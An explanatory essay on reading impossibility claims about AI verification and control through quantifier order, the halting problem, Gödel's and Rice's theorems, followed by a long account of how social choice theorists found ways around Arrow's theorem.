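# How to read impossibility claims about AI alignment and control: quantifiers, assumptions and ways out

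## Quantifiers, domains and assumptions in an impossibility claim

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing can satisfy every condition on a stated list. Physicists call such results no-go theorems. *no go theorems* (2013), a post on a computer science blog, gives familiar examples: thermodynamics rules out perpetual-motion machines, and relativity rules out faster-than-light communication. Many papers now make claims of this kind about artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that people cannot verify that an advanced system is safe, cannot align it (get it to pursue what they intend) or cannot control it (keep the power to correct or stop it). A survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), sorted the results then known by subject area and mechanism, and recommended using them to guide research effort.

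Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, observes that impossibility theorems have stopped whole research programmes in physics, yet few people have examined how they work as a tool for developing theories. The blog post says that, in practice, finding exactly how far the barrier extends matters a great deal. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) holds that even Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about combining many people's preferences, mattered mainly because it guided later work in its field. To use a theorem about AI in that way, a reader has to know what it covers, which depends largely on the words "every" and "some", their order, and the set of things they range over.

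### "For all", "there exists" and their order

A quantifier specifies whether a statement is meant to hold for every case ("for all", written ∀) or for at least one ("there exists", written ∃). Whether the statement is true also depends on its domain, the set of cases it covers. For example, "every number is at least zero" is true for the natural numbers but false for the integers. In a theorem about methods, the domain is the set of cases a method has to handle, and restricting the domain means the method has to work on only part of that set.

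Negating a claim changes each quantifier, so "every" becomes "some" and "some" becomes "every". To disprove that every program in a folder eventually stops, one needs only a single program that runs forever, but to disprove that some program in the folder stops, one has to show that all of them run forever. When a claim has two quantifiers, both change. The negation of "there exists a verifier that judges every AI system correctly" (∃ verifier ∀ system) is "for every verifier there exists a system that it misjudges" (∀ verifier ∃ system). Many impossibility theorems are negations of this sort.

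The order of quantifiers matters because "every lock has a key that opens it" does not imply "one key opens every lock". The reverse inference is valid, since if one key opens every lock, then every lock has a key. A "there exists... for all" statement is therefore stronger than the matching "for all... there exists" statement. Logicians call the invalid step from the weaker statement to the stronger one a quantifier shift. An example in writing about AI is the step from "every verifier misjudges some system" to "there is one system that every verifier misjudges".

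### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and its input and correctly reports, after finitely many steps, whether the run will ever end. Alan Turing proved in a 1937 paper that no such procedure exists. *Recursive Functions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a modern version of the proof.

Suppose D is any candidate decider, a program that reads another program and its input and prints "halts" or "runs forever". From D one can build a program G that accepts the text of any program x. G first runs D on the question whether x halts when given its own text as input. If D prints "halts", G enters an endless loop, and if D prints "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what D prints about it, so D is wrong. (If D prints nothing, it has already failed as a decider.) The argument works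 for any D, so for every decider there is a program on which it fails (∀ decider ∃ program).

G, however, is built specifically for D, and a different decider may get G right. No single program defeats all deciders. Any given program either halts on a given input or runs forever. If one trivial decider always prints "halts" and another always prints "runs forever", one of them is right about that program and input. The swapped statement, ∃ program ∀ decider, is therefore false. Keller (2006), in *Notes on Effective Computability*, likewise tells students that unsolvability concerns the construction of one algorithm for a whole family of questions, not a question about one specific machine.

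In a sense this is a cheat, because a constant answer that happens to be right teaches nobody anything. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. One of the two constant answers about this short, legible program is already correct, but nobody knows which. A correct procedure can therefore exist without anyone being able to rely on it, and a builder of AI systems needs a procedure they can rely on.

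### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

To rely on an answer, we usually need a proof of it, and Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems are about proofs. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. The first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete. The second is that no consistent formal system containing slightly more arithmetic proves its own consistency.

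Suppose the system is also sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Either the undecided statement or its negation is true, so there is a truth that the system does not prove. The order is again "for all, there exists", because each such system has a truth it cannot prove, and Gödel's method produces one mechanically from a description of the system. Readers often swap the order and conclude that some truths cannot be proved in any system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls this a common misunderstanding and points out that any statement one system cannot prove is provable in another that adopts it as an axiom.

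That remedy is as easy as the constant decider, and it has the same weakness. Adding an axiom gives a sound system only if the axiom is true, and someone must have grounds for believing it. The encyclopedia acknowledges that proving some arithmetical truths would take methods beyond ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and that mathematicians today would find such proofs open to question. The enlarged system still has an unprovable truth of its own, and so does every further extension whose axioms a machine can recognise.

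Other changes to the assumptions do open a way out, meaning that something then satisfies all the conditions. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable. Alfred Tarski showed that the same is true of elementary Euclidean geometry and of the elementary theory of the real numbers, which has both addition and multiplication. Guesses about a theorem's reach can be badly wrong. The theory of the real numbers looks richer than the arithmetic of whole numbers, but no formula in its language singles out the whole numbers among the reals, so Gödel's theorem does not apply.

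### Rice's theorem

The logician H. G. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from halting to nearly every property of a program's behaviour. The usual modern version of the theorem is about the partial function a program computes, which gives the program's output for each input that produces one and is undefined for the rest. Suppose that whenever a set contains a program, it also contains every other program that computes the same partial function. If the set contains at least one program and omits at least one, no algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether that program is in the set. The theorem requires the set both to contain a program and to omit one, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints "or" between these two conditions where its own proof needs "and".

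The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. Assume that the program that never outputs anything lacks the property (otherwise, use the opposite property), and pick a program A that has it. Given any program x, write a new program that runs x on x's own text, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like A. If x halts on its own text, the new program computes the same function as A, so it has the property. If x never halts, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. Deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore decide whether x halts on its own text.

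Rice's theorem covers properties of a program's behaviour, not of its text. Keller's example of a property it doesn't cover is "has fewer than 100 states", which can be decided by counting. The definition of behaviour also needs checking, because it affects which properties the theorem covers. Keller defines a machine's behaviour as the set of inputs it accepts, so rejecting an input and looping on it count as the same behaviour. Under this definition, the theorem doesn't cover "halts on every input", and Keller has to prove separately that this property is undecidable. The theorem does cover it if behaviour is defined as the partial function the machine computes.

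Rice described his result as the absence of any "effective general method", and added: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." He also tested whether the result depended on including programs that sometimes give no output. He restricted the domain to programs that always give one, and then further to primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Even with halting guaranteed, there is still no general method for answering questions about the set of values a program produces, such as whether 17 ever appears among them.

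### Sound, complete and decidable

A verifier is a procedure that takes an AI system and reports whether it meets a stated safety property. It is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, and complete if it approves every safe one. (In Gödel's theorems, "complete" instead describes a theory that proves or refutes every statement in its language.) It is easy to achieve either one alone, since a verifier that rejects every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete. A property is decidable if some procedure always stops and gives the correct answer.

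For a prohibition, a verifier that need not always stop can be sound and complete in detecting unsafe programs, but not in approving safe ones. Pérez-Acle considers programs that must never perform one forbidden operation. A verifier can catch every unsafe program by running it until the operation occurs. But no procedure eventually approves every safe program and never an unsafe one. His proof uses a program that simulates an arbitrary machine and performs the operation only if the simulation ends, a construction he takes from an earlier argument about the containment of superintelligent AI. Approving this program means certifying that the simulated machine runs forever, and no procedure can do that for every machine that runs forever.

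Giving up completeness is more useful. A verifier that approves only programs whose text contains no forbidden operation is sound, fast and certain to stop. It rejects some safe programs, such as those where the operation is in a line that never runs. This is compatible with undecidability, which is a worst-case result. One bad case for each method is enough to establish it, and it implies nothing about how common such cases are.

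### Three shapes of claim, and what a builder needs

Someone who wants to build safe AI has to make an existential statement true, namely that there is a system that is capable, safe and shown to be safe. The negation is the universal statement that every system either lacks capability, is unsafe, or cannot be shown to be safe. Published impossibility claims take three forms, and only one of them is universal in this way.

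| Shape | Form | Example | Does it refute the builder's statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-general-method result | ∀ method ∃ system on which it fails | The halting problem; Rice's theorem | No. The builder can choose a system that the method handles. |
| Hard-instance result | ∃ system that defeats ∀ methods of a stated class | A program that misbehaves at step 1,001, against tests that approve whatever behaves well for 1,000 steps | No. The builder can choose another system. |
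| No-safe-system result | ∀ systems of a stated kind lack the property or cannot be shown to have it | "No system above a given level of capability can be shown to be safe" | Yes, if the stated kind includes every capable system. |

Pérez-Acle wrote the program in the middle row as a control for his Goldbach program. It tests the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and performs the forbidden operation when it finds a counterexample. The result depends on the narrow class of methods, since a wider class could include a verifier that always answers "unsafe", which is right about this program. Similarly, if a builder accepts only proofs from one fixed theory, there is a single Gödel statement that no method within the theory can prove, but a stronger theory can prove it.

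Claims that nobody can show a system to be safe need similar care, because "can show" implicitly quantifies over methods. For any safe system, there is a sound verifier that approves only that system and rejects all others. If approval by some sound verifier were enough, every safe system would count as shown to be safe. Such a claim has content only once its author specifies what counts as evidence, for example proofs from given axioms or tests within a given budget.

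A regulator who has promised a correct verdict on every system a company submits is in a harder position than a builder, who can choose which system to build. Keeping that promise requires one verifier that works for all systems (∃ verifier ∀ system), which a no-general-method result rules out. A regulator who may refuse any system it cannot verify avoids this problem. A further premise could remove the builder's choice, for example that training produces only hard-to-verify systems, or that any system capable enough to be useful must solve the undecidable problem in every case. Either premise would turn a no-general-method result into something close to a no-safe-system result. But that conclusion would depend mainly on the premise, which would need its own proof or evidence.

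An impossibility result often can't be classed simply as universal or existential. A result that no general method exists, for example, is universal over methods and existential over systems. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) has a theorem with three quantifiers: for any checker, there exists a truth that the checker fails to confirm for all prompts. The paper concludes that there are truths AI systems "will never be able to prove". This matches the theorem's quantifier order if it means that each fixed system has some truth it cannot prove, which may differ between systems. The theorem does not support the reading that a single truth is closed to all AI systems, present and future, because that reading changes the order of the quantifiers. The paper also allows that AI may prove things now unknown to humanity.

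The order of the quantifiers is also hard to see in ordinary English. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states that no "universal algorithmic procedure" can certify the safe behaviour of a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". (AGI is a system with abilities across the whole range of human tasks.) "Universal" means that the procedure would have to work for every such system. The paper also describes its first part as treating a fixed system, a single machine evaluated once against a single property. "Fixed" means that the machine does not change while someone examines it. It cannot mean that some particular machine defeats every verifier, because either a verifier that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" would be right about that machine. The theorem rules out only the combination of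 all three properties, so it leaves room for a verifier that lacks one of them, such as one that is infallible and fast but fails to certify some safe systems.

### Five steps for reading an impossibility claim

1. Write the claim with its quantifiers, in order.
2. Name the classes they range over: which AI systems, and which methods of verification, training or control.
3. List the assumptions, both those the author states and those the proof uses without comment.
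4. Relax the assumptions one at a time, and record for each change whether the goal becomes "possible", is "still impossible" or remains "unknown".
5. Compare the theorem with the conclusion that its author or its readers draw from it.

Each entry in the fourth step has its own standard of evidence. "Possible" requires an example that meets all the remaining conditions and a note of what the example gives up, because a useless verifier that approves everything can sometimes meet those conditions too. "Still impossible" requires a new proof under the weaker assumption, like the one Rice gave for programs that always produce an output. If neither exists, the entry is "unknown", however plausible a guess may be.

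Pérez-Acle's theorem on forbidden operations is a useful example because he names his assumptions. Stated with its quantifiers, the claim is that for every sound rulebook there exists a safe program that the rulebook does not approve. He writes the program down: it searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never approve this program, so the program never performs the operation and is safe. The systems covered are programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The methods covered are finite rulebooks that come with machine-checkable evidence for every approval. The proof also assumes that the verifier must judge the program as submitted, without altering it or supervising its run. The forbidden operation is a specified event, which he acknowledges is not a model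 of harm.

| Change to one assumption | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier may refuse some safe programs | Possible | The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel admits only the extensions it can prove safe. |
| Only the first T steps of a run count | Possible, at a cost | Running the program for T steps settles the matter, but no verifier that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. |
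| The gatekeeper may supervise the run | Possible | A monitor blocks the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. |
| The verifier may flip coins, if it is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program | Still impossible | Such a verifier would yield an ordinary one that is always right. |
| Only the first T steps count, and both verdicts must come with short evidence that is quick to check | Unknown | A positive answer would settle an open question in complexity theory. |

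Pérez-Acle helps again with the fifth step, because he explicitly does not conclude that deployed AI agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* is less careful. It correctly states that no algorithm reliably determines a non-trivial property of arbitrary programs, but then suggests that one AI agent cannot find out from another's source code how the other makes decisions, or even find this out about itself. This does not follow, because the theorem quantifies over all programs and the conclusion concerns only one or two. People who replied pointed out that it is easy to prove that a program consisting only of "return 0" halts, and that any program that passes the type checker in Idris or Coq is guaranteed to halt. Another objected that the same reasoning would stop anyone from showing any property of any program. Whether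 an agent could analyse a particular rival depends on how that rival is built, which Rice's theorem does not address.

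## How social choice theorists mapped the ways out of Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgments into collective ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow presented his impossibility theorem in a 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Researchers in the field have since spent about seventy years relaxing the theorem's conditions and recording which rules then become available.

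The difficulty that Arrow generalised already appears with three voters and three options. Suppose voter 1 ranks A above B above C (ABC for short), voter 2 ranks them BCA, and voter 3 ranks them CAB. A majority prefers A to B (voters 1 and 3), B to C (voters 1 and 2), and C to A (voters 2 and 3), so majority voting produces a cycle with no best option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. These three rankings are a convenient test for each way out of Arrow's theorem.

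### Five conditions and their quantifiers

Arrow considered all possible rules, where Condorcet had studied one. A profile is a list of rankings, one for each person, with ties allowed. A rule takes a profile and compares every pair of options on the group's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, for a fixed group of people and a fixed set of options:

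- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every profile.
- Social ordering: for every profile, the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: for every profile and every pair of options, if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: for every pair of options and every two profiles, if each person compares x and y the same way in both profiles, so does the social ranking.
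- Non-dictatorship: for every person, there is some profile and some pair of options where that person strictly prefers x to y and the social ranking does not put x above y.

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least two people and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. With the quantifiers spelled out, any rule that gives a result for every profile must fail to produce a ranking on some profile, override a unanimous preference on some profile, violate independence between some two profiles, or have one person who dictates on every profile.

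This is a no-general-method result, because the troublesome profile depends on the rule. The cyclic profile defeats majority voting, but a three-way tie is an acceptable result for it. A tie is a ranking, it overrides no unanimous preference, and it copies no single voter. Independence cannot fail on one profile, since it compares two. (A rule that always declared a tie would fail elsewhere, on any profile where everyone prefers A to B.)

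The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson wanted only a social ordering for the preferences people actually have, so Arrow's theorem does not limit their approach. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems for a single profile by replacing independence with a neutrality condition. Under that condition, two pairs of options must get the same social comparison if people's preferences over them follow the same pattern. Samuelson ridiculed the condition, with good reason. It would treat taking money from rich Peter to give to poor Paul the same as taking money from poor Peter to give to rich Paul, because Paul favours both transfers and Peter opposes both.

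Relaxing one of Arrow's conditions can have three outcomes. It may allow an acceptable rule, or a degenerate one that meets the remaining conditions but that nobody would want to use. Or the impossibility may survive because the original condition was stronger than the proof needed. Telling an acceptable rule from a degenerate one takes judgment as well as mathematics, and Arrow described his conditions as value judgments.

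### Restricting the domain

Each of three people can rank three options in 13 ways, counting ties, so there are 2,197 possible combinations of rankings, or profiles. Arrow required a rule to give a result for every profile because people might choose the rule without "prior knowledge of the tastes of individuals". By the same reasoning, the condition is too strong when they do know something about those tastes in advance. Arrow gave the example of people who care only about their own consumption. A rule for dividing a pie among such people need not handle somebody who wants a smaller slice.

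The best-known domain restriction comes from Duncan Black, a Scottish economist. A profile is single-peaked if one can arrange the options along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences over tax rates often have this shape. Black proved in 1948 that, if the number of voters is odd, majority voting on single-peaked profiles always produces a ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, whose favourite is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are ordered along the line. Majority voting also meets Arrow's remaining conditions, provided the domain is varied enough that every voter sometimes loses, so this way out leads to an acceptable rule.

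The cyclic profile doesn't fit on any line. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last, but voter 1 ranks C last, voter 2 ranks A last and voter 3 ranks B last, so none of the three options can be in the middle. If voter 3 switched from CAB to CBA, everyone would fit the line A–B–C, and majority voting would rank B first, C second and A third. B is the favourite of voter 2, who would then be the median voter.

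In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen showed that a weaker condition, value restriction, also prevents majority cycles. Among any three options, at least one must have a position (first, middle or last) in which nobody ranks it. Single-peaked profiles meet this condition because nobody ranks the middle option last. The cyclic profile violates it because each option occupies each position exactly once.

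Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, argue that whether a restriction helps depends on the structure of the preferences it permits. The number of rankings it permits is a poor guide. With three voters, for example, four strict rankings fit the line A–B–C, which gives 64 profiles, and majority voting cycles on none of them. If voters may instead hold only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, there are just 27 profiles, but six of them produce a cycle.

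The definition of a single-peaked domain also depends on the order of its quantifiers. It can require only that each profile fit some line, which may differ from profile to profile, or that a single line fit every profile. The first, weaker version is enough for majority voting to produce a ranking. Barberà and colleagues explain that under the stronger version, no group of voters can get a result they all prefer by misreporting their preferences. Elizabeth Penn, John Patty and Sean Gailmard showed in 2011 that the weaker version does not guarantee this.

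### Judging whether a restriction is realistic

A restriction on preferences that avoids an impossibility theorem is useful only if people's preferences satisfy it. Barberà and colleagues ask for reasons to accept a restriction other than that it avoids the theorem. Single-peakedness has such reasons in some settings, since people may want a public service close to home or a candidate close to their own position on a left-right scale. The opposite shape, in which people like an option more the further it is from some point, makes sense when the choice is where to put something unpleasant. Many other conditions in the literature are harder to motivate.

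In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen warned that even the weakest conditions for consistent majorities fail easily in many real situations. His example was dividing a cake among people who each want only a bigger slice. If three people start with equal slices, two can vote to share the third person's slice between them. The third can then win one of them over by offering an even larger slice, and this can go on without end. Sen expected more agreement on other issues, such as a government's failure to prevent a famine, which would anger the public.

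The political scientists Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showed that majority cycles return when options differ in several respects, such as tax and defence spending, even if each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Only very restrictive assumptions prevent this. Ordering options along a single line therefore suits a debate about one issue much better than a choice between whole party programmes.

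Some theorists have suggested that discussion could produce the required structure. People who talk an issue through might come to agree on what it is about, and so arrange the options along the same line, while still disagreeing about which is best. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea in a 2013 study of deliberative opinion polls, comparing participants' preferences before and after group discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the results as consistent with the hypothesis, but adds that further empirical work is needed. Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello have questioned whether deliberation produces this kind of agreement.

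Black's theorem guarantees a ranking when all the voters in a profile have single-peaked preferences along the same line, but the experiments suggest only that discussion sometimes moves a group closer to that condition. Such a shift might make cycles less frequent without making them impossible.

### Stronger theorems from weaker domain conditions

Other researchers restricted the domain to find out how little variety in preferences the impossibility needs. They worked with free triples, which are sets of three options that everyone may rank in any way. Arrow's 1951 version of the theorem required only one free triple. In 1957 Julian Blau showed that this version was false when there are more than three options, and he repaired it by requiring every triple to be free. In his 1963 edition Arrow adopted the unrestricted domain, which is simpler to state but stronger than the proof needs.

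Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite found a much weaker sufficient condition in 1979. They called a domain saturating if a chain of free triples connects any two pairs of options. If everyone has the same saturating set of possible preferences, every rule that produces rankings and satisfies weak Pareto and independence is a dictatorship. Arrow's argument yields a dictator on each free triple. Two triples that share a pair of options must have the same dictator, since two people who disagree about that pair cannot both get their way. Because a chain connects any two pairs, the same person is the dictator over all the options.

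These results limit Arrow's own exception for selfish people. When there are several goods to divide, selfish people can still disagree about which bundle of goods they prefer. Georges Bordes and Michel Le Breton proved in 1989 that such preferences vary enough for the dictatorship result to hold in standard models of an economy with private goods. Le Breton and Weymark's *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* surveys this research, which replaces the unrestricted domain with the kinds of preferences and options found in economic models. Slight changes to these models sometimes allow rules without a full dictator, but most of these rules are unattractive because they still have partial dictators.

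Rejecting Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain is therefore not enough to escape his theorem, which can still hold when some of the 2,197 profiles never occur. A restriction on the domain has to remove the particular kind of variety that the strongest known proof uses.

### Allowing something less than a ranking

Arrow first defended the ordering condition by saying that social choices should reflect rationality. Critics replied that a society is not a person, and he later argued, more practically, that the final choice should not depend on the path taken to it. In the cyclic profile it does, so whoever sets the agenda chooses the result. If the voters compare A with B first and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with A against C, B wins.

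In 1973 the economist Charles Plott showed that avoiding this does not require a full ranking. Strict social preference must be transitive (if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z), but ties need not be. Sen had already proved in 1969 that a rule can meet this weaker requirement along with Arrow's other conditions, but he noted that few people would find his rule attractive.

Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, proved that every such rule has a group of oligarchs. If all the oligarchs strictly prefer x to y, the rule puts x above y, and if even one of them does, the rule cannot put y above x. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), Gibbard called the result "a dilemma as embarrassing as Arrow's".

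Suppose voters 2 and 3 are the oligarchs for the cyclic profile. Both prefer C to A, so C ranks above A. They disagree about A and B, and about B and C, so B ties with both A and C even though C ranks above A. Voter 1's preferences have no effect. Making all three voters oligarchs excludes no one, but every pair is then a tie because the voters don't all agree on any pair. In a large electorate where everyone is an oligarch, a single objector could block any strict social preference.

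*An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper* (Weymark, 2014) recounts that Gibbard wrote a companion paper for a Harvard seminar that Arrow, Sen and the philosopher John Rawls taught in 1968–69. Gibbard's companion paper, *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014), traces the impossibility mainly to two requirements, independence and what he calls fixity. Fixity requires that a single social preference relation determine the choice whichever options are available. Giving up fixity doesn't automatically help, though. In 1993 Sen proved an impossibility closely resembling Arrow's without requiring any internal consistency among social choices.

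Another way out is to let the rule leave some pairs of options uncompared. A rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone strictly prefers it never produces a cycle, but it gives no guidance on the cyclic profile or on any other issue that divides people.

### Dropping Pareto or allowing a dictator

Without the weak Pareto condition, a rule can impose a fixed ranking, such as alphabetical order, whatever people want. It can also always return the reverse of one person's ranking, which makes that person an inverse dictator. With voter 1 as the inverse dictator, the cyclic profile yields CBA. Both rules are degenerate, although they satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions.

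Still, unanimity sometimes deserves little respect. Two men may both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, and their beliefs cannot both be right. This objection depends on uncertainty about what the options will lead to, so it is weaker when everyone knows the outcomes.

Dropping non-dictatorship allows dictatorships. But when the domain is restricted, the condition can count the wrong person as a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Arrow's theorem gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Under majority voting he is always on the winning side, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition even though he only follows others. Anyone who relaxes one condition therefore has to check that the remaining ones still exclude what they were meant to exclude.

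### Weakening independence

Almost all familiar methods of voting on three or more options violate independence. A classic example is the rule Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed in 1781. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. In the cyclic profile, every option is first once, second once and last once, so all three tie at 3 points.

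Now suppose voter 2 changes from BCA to BAC. A scores 4 points, B scores 3 and C scores 2, so A moves above B. No voter has changed how they rank A against B, so the rule violates independence. The rule also rewards some dishonest votes. Suppose there are four options, scored from 3 down to 0, and the true rankings are ABCD, BACD and BACD. B wins by 8 points to 7. If the first voter submits ACDB instead, B drops to 6 points and A wins. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people.

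Whether Borda's rule is an acceptable way out depends on the reason for requiring independence. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, thinks the best reason is to prevent spoilers, and gives an example based on the 2016 US Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 35% rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third, and 25% rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third. If only first choices count, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. Kasich would win if the Rubio supporters moved Rubio from first place to last. No voter would have changed their mind about Kasich and Trump, so independence rules out counting only first choices.

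Maskin's weaker condition also rules it out, while allowing Borda's rule. The condition requires the social comparison of two options to stay the same across two profiles only if each voter compares them the same way in both, with the same number of other options between them. Nobody in the primary example puts Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so the condition applies there. It does not apply when voter 2 changes from BCA to BAC, because C is no longer between B and A. Maskin argues that an option in between indicates a stronger preference. For an observer with no prior information distinguishing the options, the expected gap in value between two of them is larger when a third lies between them.

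Maskin proves that this weaker condition removes the impossibility and leaves only one possible rule, Borda's. His proof assumes a very large electorate (formally, a continuum of voters) whose members rank the options without ties. The rule must also satisfy unrestricted domain, equal treatment of voters and of options, two mild requirements and a technical continuity condition.

The proof starts from the cyclic profile, with a third of the voters holding each ranking. Suppose a rule puts A above B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, held by different voters. If the rule treats options equally, it must put B above C in the renamed profile. If it also treats voters equally, it must put B above C in the original profile too, because only who holds each ranking has changed. Renaming again puts C above A, which completes a cycle that no ranking can contain. Starting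 with B above A leads to the same contradiction. Any rule that produces a ranking and treats voters and options equally must therefore tie all three options, as Borda's does.

Maskin also checks that his result needs each of its conditions. For each one, he names a rule that becomes available when he drops that condition and keeps the others. One of these rules is by Gabriel Gendler, whose *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) studies alternatives to Borda's rule under weaker independence conditions.

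| Condition dropped | A rule other than Borda's that meets the rest |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting |
| Weaker independence | Runoff voting |
| Equal treatment of voters | Borda's rule with more weight for some voters |
| Equal treatment of options | Borda's rule with an extra point per voter for one option |
| More support for an option breaks ties in its favour | Declaring all options tied whatever people prefer |
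| If separate groups reach the same strict ranking, its top option stays on top when they merge | A formula by Gendler for three options |

Maskin's analysis also shows that one voting rule can fail on a domain where another works. Suppose voters may hold only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Majority voting can then cycle, but Borda's rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, including his original independence condition. Every voter who prefers A to B ranks them next to each other, and every voter who prefers B to A ranks C between them. The same pattern holds for the other pairs, so knowing which of two options a voter prefers is enough to know the difference in the points they receive from that voter.

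The economist Marc Fleurbaey has a different objection to independence, based on fairness. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a basket of fruit. The division is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking this requires knowing what they think of a third arrangement, in which they swap baskets, and independence rules out using that information to compare the original division with another. Fleurbaey favours a weaker condition, which also considers which options each person finds exactly as good as either of the two being compared. Some rules satisfy it together with Arrow's other conditions.

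### Using more information than rankings

The rules Arrow considered use only people's rankings of the options. If people grade the options instead, for example as excellent, good, fair or poor, a rule can order the options by their median grade. With an odd number of people, at least three, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The comparison of two options depends only on the grades those options received, so adding or removing a third option doesn't affect it. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this way out in 2007, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover it. It relies on people meaning roughly the same thing by the same grade. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people's standards may differ very widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

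Sen's way out uses utilities, which are numbers measuring how well off each person would be under each option. The invented numbers below fit the cyclic profile.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (ABC) | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Voter 2 (BCA) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Voter 3 (CAB) | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Sum | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| Worst-off person | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the numbers are comparable between people, adding them up puts A first. Ranking the options by how the worst-off person fares, in the spirit of Rawls's theory of justice, puts B first. The cycle is gone, and there is now more than one reasonable rule.

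The comparison between people makes the difference. Suppose each voter's numbers show how strongly that voter prefers one option to another, but have no common scale. Multiplying all of voter 2's numbers by ten would then leave their meaning unchanged, but the sums would become 18 for A, 67 for B and 30 for C, and B would win. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds if one adds such strengths of preference without comparisons between people. Comparisons between people are enough to escape it, even without strengths of preference. The worst-off rule needs only judgments such as "voter 2 under A is worse off than anyone under B".

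Arrow excluded these comparisons because he thought they were meaningless, as many economists did at the time. Sen replied that rough comparisons are often possible and often sufficient. Few people would doubt that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if they could not put everyone's gains and losses on one exact scale. People can also be compared by their income, health or what they are able to do, rather than by their feelings. Sen preferred such evidence because people living in lasting deprivation may learn to be content with very little.

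This answer works better for some uses of a rule than for others. Maskin points out that we can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but that no comparable experiment is known for how strong the preference is. Voters who report the strength of their preferences also have a reason to exaggerate, even when there are only two options. An official assessing poverty can use data on income and health, whereas an election has to rely on what voters report. Sen similarly considered voting procedures natural for elections and committees but unsuitable for judging social welfare.

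### Sen's "possibilist" reading

The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to show that the idea of government by the will of the people is incoherent. Sen argued that an impossibility theorem is a reason to look for the assumptions worth changing, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social choice theory calls "possibilist". He said in his lecture that Arrow's result "invites engagement, rather than resignation", and that the real issue was "the reach and reasonableness of the axioms".

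He also offered an explanation for why impossibility theorems are so common in the field. Theorists often want to show that a particular rule is the only one with certain good properties, so they add conditions until one rule is left. One more condition may leave none, which means such a proof is always close to an impossibility. For example, the conditions in Maskin's later theorem leave exactly one rule, but replacing his version of independence with Arrow's leaves none.

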